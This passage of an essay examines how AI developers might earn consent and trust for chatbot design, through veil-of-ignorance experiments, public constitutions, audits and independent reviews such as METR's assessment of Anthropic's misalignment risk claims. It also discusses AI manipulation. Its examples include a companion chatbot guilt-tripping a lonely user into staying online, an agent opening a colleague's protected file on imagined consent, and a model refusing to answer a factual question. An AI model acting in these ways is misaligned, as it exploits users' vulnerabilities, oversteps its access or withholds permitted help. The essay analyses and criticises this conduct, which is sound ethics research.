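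Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, most of whom worked at the AI company DeepMind, ran the best-known test for AI, published as *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (2023). They recruited 2,508 people for five online studies and analysed data from the 2,101 who passed a comprehension test. Each participant joined a group of four who gathered trees for a small bonus, in fields that ranged from sparse to dense. The other three players were computer programs, though in most of the studies participants believed they were human. The participant chose a rule for an AI assistant, which would either help the players in the sparsest fields or maximise the number of trees gathered by helping those in the densest. Only some participants knew which field was theirs when they chose.

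People behind the veil chose the rule that helps the worst-off more often than the informed group did. In the two largest studies, with about 890 people each, their odds of choosing it were 2.6 and 2.2 times as high. If half of an informed group chose that rule, an odds ratio of 2.6 would mean that about 72 per cent chose it behind the veil. The ratios in the four studies with positive results ranged from 2.2 to 9.3, but the highest came from only 239 recruits and has a very wide margin of error. In the fifth study, the rules had no descriptions, only the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B" above a chart, and the effect was not statistically significant. People behind the veil still mentioned fairness more often when they explained their choice. The veil seems to make people think about fairness even when the rules are not described, but they may need the descriptions before those thoughts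 change what they choose.

The researchers then gave each participant a new field and asked whether they would choose the same rule again. In the second study, some who had chosen to help the worst-off now stood to lose by it. Among them, 66 per cent of those who had chosen behind the veil kept their choice, compared with 30 per cent of the informed group. This gives some support to Rawls's belief that people would stand by such choices, although the second round was hypothetical and nobody lost money by keeping their choice.

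The researchers wrote in Nautilus that the work was a proof of concept with relatively few participants, all in the United Kingdom. A larger problem is that they offered participants only two rules. In an older experiment by Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer, 34 groups of five students chose among four ways to distribute income and had to agree unanimously. Only one group chose to maximise the income of the poorest. Most chose to maximise average income while guaranteeing a minimum, an option that Weidinger and colleagues left out.

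In *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)*, Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026) repeated the older experiment with groups of AI agents instead of students, then varied the language models behind the agents.

| Groups that agreed on each principle | Students | AI agents, main test | Chinese models | US models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do the best for the poorest | 1 | 0 | 14 | 4 |
| Maximise the average | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
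| Maximise the average above a minimum | 23 | 29 | 15 | 21 |
| Maximise the average but cap inequality | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No agreement | 7 | 3 | 4 | 6 |

The AI groups in the main test reached the students' favourite answer with less disagreement. But the answer changed a lot when the researchers changed the models. The language of the agents' instructions also mattered: 15 of 34 groups failed to agree in Spanish, and only 4 of 34 in English. This is a problem for virtual bargaining, because a developer that simulates its customers has to choose a model and a language, and can get a different "agreement" by choosing differently.

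The veil also doesn't guarantee that people agree. UniDistance, a Swiss university, describes a laboratory experiment unrelated to AI in which some participants stated their moral views behind a veil of ignorance. This made them less selfish, but it also pushed their judgements of fairness further apart, because they followed their different ideals more closely.

### Whether an imagined agreement binds anyone

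Even if a simulation perfectly predicted what Dennis would accept, one could object that an agreement he never made cannot bind him. In Dworkin's example, a man would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, when he did not know its value. On Tuesday he learns that it is worth far more. He is not obliged to sell it for $100 on Wednesday just because he would have done so on Monday.

Nozick held that only people's actual agreements can transfer what they own, and he argued against the related idea that accepting a benefit creates a debt. He imagined neighbours who set up a public address system and take turns entertaining the street. A man who has enjoyed listening for months, but never agreed to join, does not owe them a day when his turn comes. By the same reasoning, seven months of pleasant evenings do not commit Dennis to anything beyond what he signed up for.

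Defenders usually reply, as in the case of the browser company's overnight repair, that the imagined agreement is a source of reasons, not a promise. Critics then ask why the contract is needed if the reasons are sufficient on their own. The best answer is that people notice different reasons from different positions. In the harvesting game, participants all read the same descriptions of both rules, but those who did not know their own field mentioned fairness more often when they explained their choice.

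The reply is convincing for rules that limit what a company may do. It is much weaker where imagined consent takes away a real person's protection, as it does in Levine and colleagues' hard cases. An AI agent that opens a colleague's protected file because he would have agreed is like the buyer who wants the painting at Monday's price. Acting on imagined consent is sometimes defensible, as when a surgeon operates on an unconscious patient because waiting would be dangerous and the patient cannot answer. But a company that wants its chatbot to urge Dennis to stay has no such excuse, because it can ask him, preferably when he is not about to leave.

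### Asking a thousand Americans

Public consultation uses real people, but it does not fully answer Dworkin's objection, because a thousand respondents cannot promise anything on Dennis's behalf. They can, however, give reasons that a theorist would miss, and perhaps influence somebody with the authority to act.

An early and well-documented example is Collective Constitutional AI, which the developer Anthropic ran with the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project. The paper *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how the public wrote a "constitution", a list of principles that a developer uses in training. The model criticises and compares its own answers by these principles, and the training favours the answers that fit them better.

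The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults who roughly matched the population in age, gender, income and region. They screened out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because such people had produced unusable data in a pilot. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) reproduces the invitation, "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" Participants voted on statements on Polis, an online platform, and could add their own after voting on enough of other people's. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements. They later removed duplicates, nonsense and anything that training on a constitution could not achieve, such as a demand that the AI report crimes, leaving 275 statements.

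Polis sorted the voters into two groups by how they voted. For each statement, the researchers multiplied the share of one group that agreed by the share of the other. For example, a statement supported by 95 per cent of one group and 45 per cent of a group half its size has 78 per cent support overall but scores only 0.43. A statement with 75 per cent support in both groups scores 0.56 and ranks higher. The researchers set the cut-off at 0.723, or about 85 per cent support in each group if the two agree equally, so that the public's constitution would contain 95 ideas, as many as Anthropic's own. They then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions to "choose the response that" best fits each one.

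*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes this process as a kind of rule by the majority, which is a little unfair because the method blocks a statement that a large minority rejects. But it protects a minority only if its members vote alike. Lonely people who use companion chatbots every night might be few and split between both groups, in which case the method would give them no special protection.

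About half of the public's ideas also appeared in Anthropic's constitution. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people. Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test, and scored about the same as the other model in mathematics and general knowledge. It also behaved differently in ways that fit its rules. For example, it explained the scientific consensus when asked whether the moon landing was faked, while the other model declined to answer.

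The experiment did not directly measure whether the model obeyed the public's rules. *C3AI* (2025) observed that nobody had yet studied how far a model trained this way follows any particular principle. The participants wrote most of the statements, which gave them unusual freedom over the content, but the researchers set the task, the cut-off and the final wording. The rules governed a research model, and the procedure did not oblige Anthropic to apply them to its products.

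### Consultations in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's exercise gave the public less control. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes the company's survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries on its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI chose the prompts and generated four answers to each. Participants ranked the answers and explained their rankings, but did not review the document itself. The company then had a model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, and found that participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80 per cent of the time. Staff and software turned the disagreements into proposed amendments, and OpenAI decided internally which to accept.

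LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that OpenAI clarified its rules on political content but rejected two changes with substantial support. One would have allowed more political content tailored to individuals, and the other would have allowed erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI put off for further research. OpenAI's defence is that its reviewers considered risks the participants could not see. Someone ranking a single political message cannot judge the effect of a campaign that sends ten million of them. This is a good argument for not treating a survey as binding, but the same discretion would let a company reject a limit that cost it money. OpenAI did not take the final proposals back to the participants, so they had no chance to object. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) said that the company was still investing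 in this kind of consultation.

California has run a public version, Engaged California, which invited every resident to comment on AI from May 2026. *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026), a news item based on the governor's announcement, reports that the three themes with the most support were making AI companies answer for harm they cause, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for where and how people can use AI safely. The state chose the subject, and the results aren't binding either, since they will only "help guide" its policy. People who volunteer their views may also differ from those who don't. However, voters can remove a government that ignores them, while OpenAI's respondents have no similar power over the company.

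In a citizens' assembly, a group of people, usually randomly selected, hear evidence and discuss it before making recommendations, which requires more of them than answering a survey. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposes a global assembly independent of both governments and the leading AI companies, and Citizens' Track on AI campaigns for community assemblies within international AI governance. Independence would prevent the companies from choosing the questions, but an assembly independent of every government could not enforce its conclusions unless a government adopted them.

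### What these methods can settle about engaging design

Imagined agreement is a good way to establish whose complaints count when deciding how a companion chatbot may respond to a user who wants to leave. These include the complaints of Dennis's sister and of the heaviest users. Establishing how much harm the chatbot's messages do requires studies of real users.

Consultation is better at revealing complaints that designers have overlooked, as the public's rules on disability did in Anthropic's case, than at handling cases where people's wants are part of the problem. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out that a record of someone's preferences mixes lasting values with impulse, social pressure and addiction. Companies then measure a wish for real connection as "engagement", which doesn't distinguish compulsive use from satisfaction. If a survey shows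 people two replies to "good night" and asks which is nicer, they may well choose the clinging one. OpenAI concedes that its participants judged each behaviour in isolation, without weighing trade-offs such as emotional reliance.

General rules do not avoid the problem. One rule in the public's constitution is to choose the friendliest response, and hardly anyone would vote against that. But at bedtime, a model could read it as a reason to let Dennis go or to say that it will miss him. Huang and colleagues left the model to resolve conflicts between principles.

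Better survey questions would help. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) tested two constitutions by asking people which they preferred for themselves and, separately, which should govern AI for the whole US population. Someone might want a clingy companion chatbot for herself but not want it to be everyone's default. Researchers could also ask people to choose a rule as though they might turn out to be among the loneliest users. This veil of ignorance would be weaker than the one in the harvesting game, because participants in the game did not know their field, while most survey respondents already know whether they are lonely.

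Even a well-designed consultation leaves the decision with whoever commissioned it. Daly (2026), in *AI needs public oversight, not just corporate control*, suggests that before schools and public agencies sign a contract for AI, they should be required to publish the terms in plain language, give the people affected time to question them, and explain which concerns changed the final agreement. A developer could do the same for its rules on goodbyes. It could still overrule the public, but it would have to give its reasons, and people could see whether those reasons had more to do with users' welfare or with revenue.

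## How a contract could ground trust between developers and the public

Even if a developer publishes fair rules for its chatbot and gives good reasons for them, people still need grounds for believing that the developer will follow them. Suppose the company that makes Dennis's chatbot announces that the chatbot will never pressure users to stay in a conversation. Dennis can't inspect the software or see what it writes to anyone else, so believing the announcement means trusting the company. Whether that trust is justified depends on how trustworthy the company is and on what would happen to it if it broke its word.

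### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust is a willingness to depend on another party, trustworthiness is the quality that warrants that dependence, and reliance is the dependence itself. A commuter with no car relies on the train even if she does not trust the railway. Her neighbour may be trustworthy with a spare key, though she has never trusted him with one.

Psychologists find similar gaps in how people treat AI. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) reports that some people say they trust an AI system but don't use it. Others call AI moral advisers less trustworthy than human ones, but change their judgements about as much after hearing from either. People also form impressions from minimal cues, so a system can seem trustworthy without being so. Usage figures therefore don't show that customers trust a company,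 and customers may trust a company that doesn't deserve it.

Many philosophers argue that people can only rely on an AI system, not trust it, because trust requires the other party to have good will or to respond to commitments. Everett and colleagues think this may be correct, but they point out that people talk and act as if AI could have good intentions. Participants in one study found it natural to say "I trust the AI" and odd to say the same of the moon. A contract can largely avoid this dispute because the promise comes from a company, which can keep or break its word. Talk of trustworthy AI can even help the company by shifting attention from the people who built the software to the software itself.

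Companies and governments often want to raise trust because people who distrust a product may not adopt it. But more trust can make people worse off. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all companion apps keep conversations private and half sell them. A customer gains 5 from a private app and loses 10 from one that sells conversations. If 40 people who cannot tell the apps apart choose at random, 20 of them gain 100 in total and the other 20 lose 200, so the group loses 100. A publicity campaign that brings in another 40 people doubles the loss. A reliable label would do more good, even though it would lower trust in half the apps. Everett and colleagues likewise argue that trust should match how trustworthy a system is, and warn that developers can misuse labels.

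High trust is not necessarily stable either. *Stability of AI Governance Systems* (Lai, Liang and Huang, 2026) presents a mathematical model of how public trust in government AI and controversies about it affect each other. Each person's trust depends on the trust of people around them, their own initial outlook and current controversies. Controversies depend on past controversies and past trust. In the model, whether the system recovers from a disturbance depends on factors such as how strongly controversies lead to further controversy and how long people remember them, but not on the initial level of trust. As a simplified example, if each month's controversy is 80 per cent as large as the last, a scandal of size 10 shrinks to 8 and then 6.4. At 110 per cent, it grows to 11 and then 12.1.

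In this model, a highly trusted system can collapse after a shock that a less trusted one survives. Lai and colleagues have not estimated the model's parameters from real cases, so it shows what could happen rather than what usually does. They also stress that stable trust does not guarantee fairness, since people may keep trusting a company that treats them badly.

### From a promise to warranted trust

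A contract can give the public good reason to trust a developer if it meets four conditions. First, the developer must state a commitment specific enough to break. "The chatbot will answer a goodbye without asking the user to stay" is specific enough, but "We care about your wellbeing" is too vague. Second, outsiders need a way to check whether the developer is keeping the commitment. Third, a breach must have consequences for the developer. Finally, the public needs the power to revise the terms or withdraw its permission, because the developer may keep a promise that turns out to be the wrong one.

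Hobbes argued that covenants need enforcement because, without it, whoever performs first has no assurance that the other side will follow. This explains why the checks and costs matter for Dennis, who pays and confides in the chatbot before he can find out how the company will treat him. But Hobbes's sovereign answers to nobody, so his theory offers little help with the public's power to revise the terms.

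Locke fills this gap. He argued that the people could take power back from rulers who betrayed them, and he called the power entrusted to rulers "fiduciary". Whether developers owe their users legal duties of this kind is a separate question. Locke said the people should judge whether rulers had broken their trust, just as anyone who appoints a deputy judges how the deputy has behaved. He thought people would put up with great mistakes and many bad laws, and would revolt only after a long series of abuses.

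The same is probably true of AI. Hardly anyone will campaign to close a company because its chatbot once pressured a user to stay when they said goodbye, so withdrawing permission has to be a last resort, and checks and penalties have to deal with ordinary breaches.

### When a promise is credible

Suppose a developer has promised not to use a certain retention tactic, such as the clinging goodbye. Breaking the promise would earn it 10 million. Outsiders would have a 20 per cent chance of detecting the breach, and detection would cost the developer 30 million in fines, refunds and departing customers. Its expected loss is 0.2 × 30 million, or 6 million. Since cheating would leave it 4 million better off on average, the promise is not credible.

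If the chance of detection rises to 50 per cent, the expected loss is 15 million, so cheating leaves the developer 5 million worse off and the promise becomes credible. In general, the promise is credible when the chance of detection multiplied by the loss is greater than the gain. In this example, the chance must be above one in three. A government that could not get the chance of detection above 20 per cent could achieve the same result by raising the loss above 50 million.

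This model leaves out several things, starting with false accusations. Chatbots vary their answers, and an honest company's chatbot might occasionally produce an unintended clinging reply. Suppose auditors catch 50 per cent of cheats but also wrongly penalise 20 per cent of honest companies. An honest company then expects to lose 6 million, while a cheat gains 10 million and expects to lose 15 million, a net loss of 5 million. Cheating is once again the better choice. Auditors have to distinguish deliberate or careless breaches from accidents, or the penalty becomes a much weaker deterrent.

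The model also assumes that the company can pay. A startup with only 12 million to lose faces an expected loss of 6 million at a 50 per cent chance of detection, so the threatened 30 million does not deter it. A manager who collects a bonus this year and leaves next year may also not care about a fine that arrives in four years. Nobody outside the company knows the true figures, so people have to guess how strong its incentives are.

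Some companies would keep this promise at a 20 per cent chance of detection, even if they could make more money by breaking it, because the people who run them think they should. But outsiders can't easily tell which companies these are, and the people in charge may change.

Finally, the calculation leaves out harm to users. If a tactic earns 10 million, the promise is equally credible whether the tactic would do 2 million or 200 million worth of damage. The public can use the calculation to judge whether a company is likely to keep a rule, but still has to decide whether the rule is good.

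### Trusting regulation rather than a model

Knowles and Richards (2021) argue in *The Sanction of Authority* that ordinary people should not have to judge AI systems at all. They criticize a standard account of trust, in which a person assesses another party's ability, benevolence and integrity, decides whether to take a risk, acts, and then learns from the result.

The public can do little of this with AI. Most people lack the expertise to assess a model, and they often don't know they are dealing with one. There are too many systems for anyone to keep track of. In many cases people also cannot refuse to deal with a system, so they cannot punish a bad one by avoiding it.

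People have solved this problem in other areas by trusting a system of rules and sanctions. A hospital patient assumes that someone in a white coat is a doctor and does not investigate the doctor's training, because she expects other people to have done so. Knowles and Richards conclude that the public can sensibly trust "AI-as-an-institution", meaning the rules for AI and the resources for enforcing them, rather than any model or company.

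Drawing on the sociologist Anthony Giddens, they say such a system must publicly do three things: make clear what counts as trustworthy AI, punish those who break the rules, and give enforcers real power that is itself subject to checks. Developers would write detailed documentation for expert auditors. Decisions about particular systems would build up into something like case law, so auditors could compare new products with those that earlier auditors had passed or rejected.

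Knowles and Richards think it helps when authorities announce that they have found and stopped a harmful system. They also claim that explaining a model's inner workings to the public can reduce trust, because the explanation suggests that each person has to judge the model alone. This is compatible with Abiri's demand for reasons that ordinary people can follow, which is about a model's rules rather than its inner workings. Dennis needs to know what the rule on goodbyes is, why somebody chose it, and where to complain, but not how the network produces a sentence.

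The argument about expertise applies to Dennis because he is no better able than anyone else to find out how the company trained the app. This holds even if choosing the app and knowing that he is talking to software make him different from the person Knowles and Richards describe.

A more serious worry is that Knowles and Richards's proposal may only move the problem to the regulator. A regulator can be short of money or too close to the industry, and the public can't assess its technical work either. They could reply that lay people can judge a regulator by its public record, including whether it has ever fined a large company, whether courts have overturned its decisions, and whether it publishes its reasons. This reply is fairly good, although a weak regulator could stage a few impressive cases against small firms and leave the large ones alone. *Trust, trustworthiness and AI governance*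 argues that researchers should study AI applications, administrative practice and regulation together, which makes sense if a failure in any of them can make the public's trust unwarranted.

### A well-behaved system without authority

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the right objectives and behave safely. Abiri argues that a well-aligned system can still lack legitimacy, because alignment does not settle who had the right to choose its objectives. Even a perfectly benevolent AI could face a crisis of legitimacy if the people subject to it saw no reason to accept the authority of those who made its rules.

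Abiri's main evidence is social media. The platforms made it much easier for people to speak, organise and reach an audience, yet the public came to ask why a handful of firms should set the rules for speech. The example is suggestive but not conclusive, because many critics also thought the platforms did harm. It is hard to say how much of the anger was about the firms' authority and how much was about their performance.

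Suppose the company behind Dennis's chatbot retrains it to always answer his goodbye with a plain good night. The chatbot now behaves as it should, but the company made the change on its own and could reverse it next week without asking or telling anyone. Dennis is treated well only as long as the company wishes. A contract would entitle him to the plain good night and require someone other than the company to agree before the rule changed.

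Abiri recommends that rules for AI take legal form, which includes publishing them, keeping them reasonably stable and recording every change. Legal form tends to make people see power as legitimate. In research from China that Abiri cites, people regarded policies as more legitimate when the government had followed legal forms, even when the policy was online censorship and there were no independent courts. Signs of fair treatment had a larger effect than legal form did.

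This evidence supports the recommendation but also shows its danger. Legal form made people more willing to accept censorship without giving them more say over it. A system can therefore seem more legitimate without being so, just as trust can rise without trustworthiness. Abiri calls this risk "legitimacy-washing", where a company publishes rules that do not constrain it or holds consultations that give nobody a voice.

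Abiri proposes "public constitutional AI", in which a public body would adopt the principles that govern a model, publish its reasons and amend the principles through public procedures. Auditors would check the model's behaviour against the principles. The developer would need the public body's agreement to change them, whereas Anthropic remained free to ignore the result of its experiment with a public constitution. The developer would still have to solve the technical problem of alignment, which is getting the model to follow the principles.

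### What changes people's trust

If Knowles and Richards are right, people's trust in an AI service should depend heavily on their trust in the institutions behind it. Schmager, Grøder and colleagues found this in interviews with 20 people in Norway in 2022 (*Exploring citizens' stances on AI in public services*, 2024). They built a prototype welfare website that would predict how long someone's sick leave would last, to help caseworkers decide where to focus. Participants could read about the data, the model and their right to refuse, and then chose whether to let the service use the prediction in the scenario.

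Nineteen of the 20 agreed, some of them without reading all the information. "I don't have time to read all this, but I trust the government," one participant said. Another participant's comment suggested less trust in telecoms companies, because they sell information to others. Many were reassured that a human caseworker would be involved, partly because they wanted someone to complain to. After trying the prototype, about 40 per cent of participants were more comfortable with the idea of such AI and 20 per cent were less comfortable.

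The study is small, Norwegians trust their government unusually strongly, and no participant's real benefits depended on the answer. It still illustrates well how trust can replace reading. Some of these agreements are little better evidence of informed consent than Dennis's ticked box, but they may have been sensible if Norwegian institutions would in fact catch and correct a misuse of the data. Schmager and colleagues ask whether this kind of trust is enough for a fully informed agreement. A company that copies the government's consent screen can't assume that it has earned the same trust.

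Announcing safeguards seems to do little to change people's minds. *Governmental AI projects and perceived trustworthiness*, by Kleizen, van Dooren and Verhoest, reports two survey experiments in Belgium. All participants read about three government projects that used AI to find damaged roads, flag suspicious tax returns and follow crowds at events through their mobile phones, and read that independent experts had questions about privacy. The researchers then gave randomly chosen groups different information about safeguards. Some read, for example, that data lawyers would supervise the projects, and others that civil servants would review every result or check for discrimination.

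Trust and support barely differed between the groups. Information about fairness and technical robustness may have helped slightly in the second experiment, but the result was not reliable. People's existing attitudes predicted trust and support much better than the information did. Those who worried about privacy, for instance, trusted and supported the projects less. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, concludes from Kleizen's findings that governments need long-term strategies to build trust.

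Another possible explanation is that the participants had only promises to go on. The closest thing to an outside check was a group of lawyers the government had hired, and the descriptions mentioned no penalty for breaking the rules. People who discount unsupported promises would respond much as these participants did. But the experiments did not include a version with independent checks and penalties, so they cannot show whether such a version would have worked better.

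Bad news appears to have more effect on trust. In *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), another survey experiment, trust and people's sense of control both fell sharply when descriptions of government AI made its structural risks clear.

The results for companies look more encouraging. In *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies*, Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho (2025) asked people to judge descriptions of AI companies that varied in benevolence, standards, data quality, reliability and transparency. Transparency and benevolence raised trust the most. The results may differ from Belgium's because people judging a company from a short description have little else to go on, whereas Belgians already had opinions about their government. The experiment shows which descriptions win trust, but a dishonest company could write them as easily as an honest one.

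Large surveys mostly measure trust in AI systems, so their results are hard to apply to a particular developer. Everett and colleagues cite a survey of 48,340 people in which almost half said they were willing to trust AI in general. Respondents trusted AI for healthcare more than generative AI, the kind behind chatbots. A separate review of studies from many countries found average trust of 47 out of 100 in Spain and 80 in Malaysia. Everett and colleagues suggest that some differences between countries may reflect how much people trust their governments to regulate AI. That would support Knowles and Richards, though people in different countries may also use the rating scales differently.

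### An outside review of a developer's safety claims

In 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed several of Anthropic's claims about risk. Anthropic had argued in a February report that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR expected Anthropic to revise the report, and it published both its original review and an updated one so that readers could compare them.

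In October, three reviewers from METR examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed little risk from misalignment (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They had seen only the company's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

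Five days before METR published this review on 20 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was starting to get access similar to an employee's, which the three reviewers did not have. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of the information was commercially sensitive or could help malicious people. Evaluators would instead see that information and report their conclusions. Anthropic said evaluators should be expert and independent, and should not own shares in the company they evaluate.

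METR published two reports on Anthropic on 5 November. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to state its main conclusions, disclose that there were redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

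These reviews give the public some reason for trust because METR was willing to disagree with the company that gave it access. Approval from a reviewer that approves everything would mean very little. METR could see more in the November review than in the October one, but the public could see less of the basis for its conclusions, so readers have to trust METR's judgement.

In terms of the earlier calculation, the reviews raise the chance of detection but impose no fine. Anthropic also entered into the arrangement voluntarily, so it could presumably leave, and the public has no power to require a review or change its terms. The reviews concern catastrophic risks, not how a chatbot answers someone who says good night. Still, the model could be useful for companion apps, whose makers could show outside reviewers private records that they could not publish. (What such an audit should measure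 is a separate question.)

### Trust that comes from affection

The Montreal AI Ethics Institute distinguishes three kinds of trust: trust based on weighing costs and benefits, emotional trust, and "procedural" trust, which depends on laws and other controls that limit a person's risk. A contract is meant to produce procedural trust. A companion chatbot is very good at producing emotional trust, and Dennis may not feel he needs any other kind.

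Between people, affection is some evidence of trustworthiness. A friend who has listened to Dennis's troubles for seven months has given up evenings to do it, and he probably would not have done so if he didn't care about Dennis. The chatbot's maker spends little to have it respond patiently, and Dennis pays for the service. A company that intends to exploit him has at least as much reason to make its chatbot warm as a company that intends to treat him well.

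Suppose half of the companies that make such apps would keep their promises and half would not, and that nine in ten companies in both groups make a warm chatbot. If Dennis's chatbot is warm, the chance that its maker will keep its promises is still 50 per cent. Now suppose an outside audit passes nine in ten of the companies that keep their promises and three in ten of the others. A pass raises the chance to 75 per cent, so it is far better evidence about the company than seven months of the chatbot's kindness.

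But they have probably changed how he feels about it. Everett and colleagues cite early evidence that people see flattering AI tools as more intelligent and more moral. They also report that performance predicts trust less strongly for chatbots and social robots than for other automated systems, which leaves more room for other influences. The effect probably varies from person to person. People who are anxious about attachment in their relationships report less trust in AI, so we can't assume that needy people are always easily won over.

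When affection does produce trust, it also weakens the safeguards that could make that trust warranted. Because Dennis is fond of the chatbot, he has little desire to check on the company and will be slow to report it or leave. If a regulator ordered the company to change how the chatbot says goodbye, he might well side with the company.

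## Manipulation, and why it undermines consent

Affection can lead Dennis to trust a company that has done little to earn it, but influence isn't wrong just because it works through affection. Friends influence each other this way all the time. If the goodbye message manipulated Dennis, though, the company can't fairly treat his staying as a sign that he accepts how its chatbot behaves. Whether it did depends on what manipulation is, and neither philosophers nor the researchers who test AI systems agree on that.

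### Persuasion, deception, coercion and manipulation

Suppose the company wants Dennis to stay online a little longer. Its chatbot could truthfully remind him that he meant to finish planning a trip to the coast, which he can weigh against his need for sleep. This is persuasion in the narrow sense, where one party openly gives another reasons to assess. It would be deception if the chatbot falsely claimed that his plans will vanish when he logs off. The company could also threaten to delete all seven months of his conversations unless he stays.

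The threat would probably be coercion, which Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, describe as leaving someone only one acceptable option. A coerced person can still think clearly and gives in because he understands the threat, whereas manipulation interferes with the thinking itself. Carroll and colleagues treat deception as a special case of manipulation, since a false belief is only one way to lead someone's judgement astray. True statements can do it too, as when somebody tries to stop a friend from flying by talking about real recent crashes.

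The message on Dennis's screen may be deceptive if it leads him to believe falsely that the software is hurt. But he may know he is talking to software and feel guilty anyway, much as people cry at films. An account of what is wrong with the message has to cover both cases.

### What makes an influence manipulative

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2018) gives an influential definition of manipulation as hidden influence, "the covert subversion of another person's decision-making power". Suppose you love martinis but shouldn't drink, and your friends put one in front of you. You can see what they are doing, so the choice is yours, even if you choose badly. Now suppose they secretly arrange for you to come across articles about the calories in alcohol, and you stay sober. You probably chose better this time, but Susser and colleagues hold that your friends manipulated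 you, because they steered you without your knowledge.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out that most people call guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure manipulative, even though they are hard to miss. Susser and colleagues, who hold that manipulation must be hidden, accept that these cases don't count. They argue that if you know someone is making you feel guilty, either you cannot resist, which makes it coercion, or you can, and you have simply acted on bad reasons. This seems to overlook that a man can know his mother is making him feel guilty and still judge badly because of it. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman conclude in *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) that covertness is a good proxy for manipulation but sometimes misleading.

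Other definitions of manipulation concern its effect on reason. Defining it as influence that bypasses reason completely would cover hypnosis as shown in films, but hardly any everyday tactic. Counting every non-rational influence would include too much, such as photographs of diseased lungs on cigarette packets and dressing up for a date. A more promising definition is that manipulation subverts reason by making a person's judgement worse. It might do so through a false belief, an emotion that doesn't suit the situation, or attention to something that hardly matters. On this view, influence can be manipulative whether or not the person notices it.

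A third approach defines manipulation by its use of a person's weaknesses. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* defines online manipulation as covert influence that targets and exploits vulnerabilities in how people make decisions. The philosopher Joel Rudinow had proposed in 1978 that playing on a supposed weakness is enough to count as manipulation, with or without deception. This approach fits the case of Dennis, whose weakness is loneliness. But a company that prints bills in large type for customers with poor eyesight also takes account of a weakness, and it isn't manipulating them. To distinguish exploiting a weakness from allowing for one, we have to ask whether the person ends up judging better or worse, which brings us back to the subversion of reason.

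Carroll and colleagues wanted a definition of manipulation that applies to software. They identified four features in earlier definitions and found problems with requiring any of them.

- Incentives: a behaviour increases the reward a system receives in training.
- Intent: the system acts as though it were planning how its behaviour will affect some objective. (This makes no claim about whether software has a mind.)
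- Covertness: the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them.
- Harm: on one definition they discuss, the person would have been better off overall without the system's action.

Measuring harm requires a comparison. This is fairly easy for one evening, since we can compare Dennis's night with one on which the chatbot said good night. It is harder for seven months, because someone would have to estimate how he would have spent them without the app and decide whether the difference was bad for him.

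### Four hard cases

The definitions differ on whether manipulation includes an open emotional appeal, a nudge the company discloses, a role-play the user requested, or the behavior of a system that nobody intended to manipulate anyone.

| Is it manipulation? | Open appeal | Disclosed nudge | Requested role-play | Unintended effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | No | No, if the user understands the notice | No | No, since someone must intend to hide it |
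| Subverting reason | Only if the emotion is unwarranted | Only if it still distorts the choice | Only if it distorts a real decision | Yes, if carelessness can replace intent |
| Exploiting a weakness | Only if it preys on one | Yes, if it still relies on one | Only if it preys on one | Yes, if exploiting needs no intent |
| Incentives, intent, covertness and harm | Probably not, since the user is aware | Probably not | No, if the user truly assents | Yes, if the system acts as though planning |

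An open emotional appeal can be proper. A woman sees her father pick up his car keys after four glasses of wine and tells him she will be frightened all night if he drives. Her fear is reasonable and gives him a good reason to take a taxi. A mother who sobs whenever her adult son mentions moving out is just as open about her feelings, but she gives him a much worse reason to stay. Neither appeal counts as manipulation if manipulation must be hidden. Defining manipulation as the subversion of reason distinguishes the mother's appeal from the daughter's, but it requires a judgement about which emotions suit the situation, and people will sometimes disagree about that.

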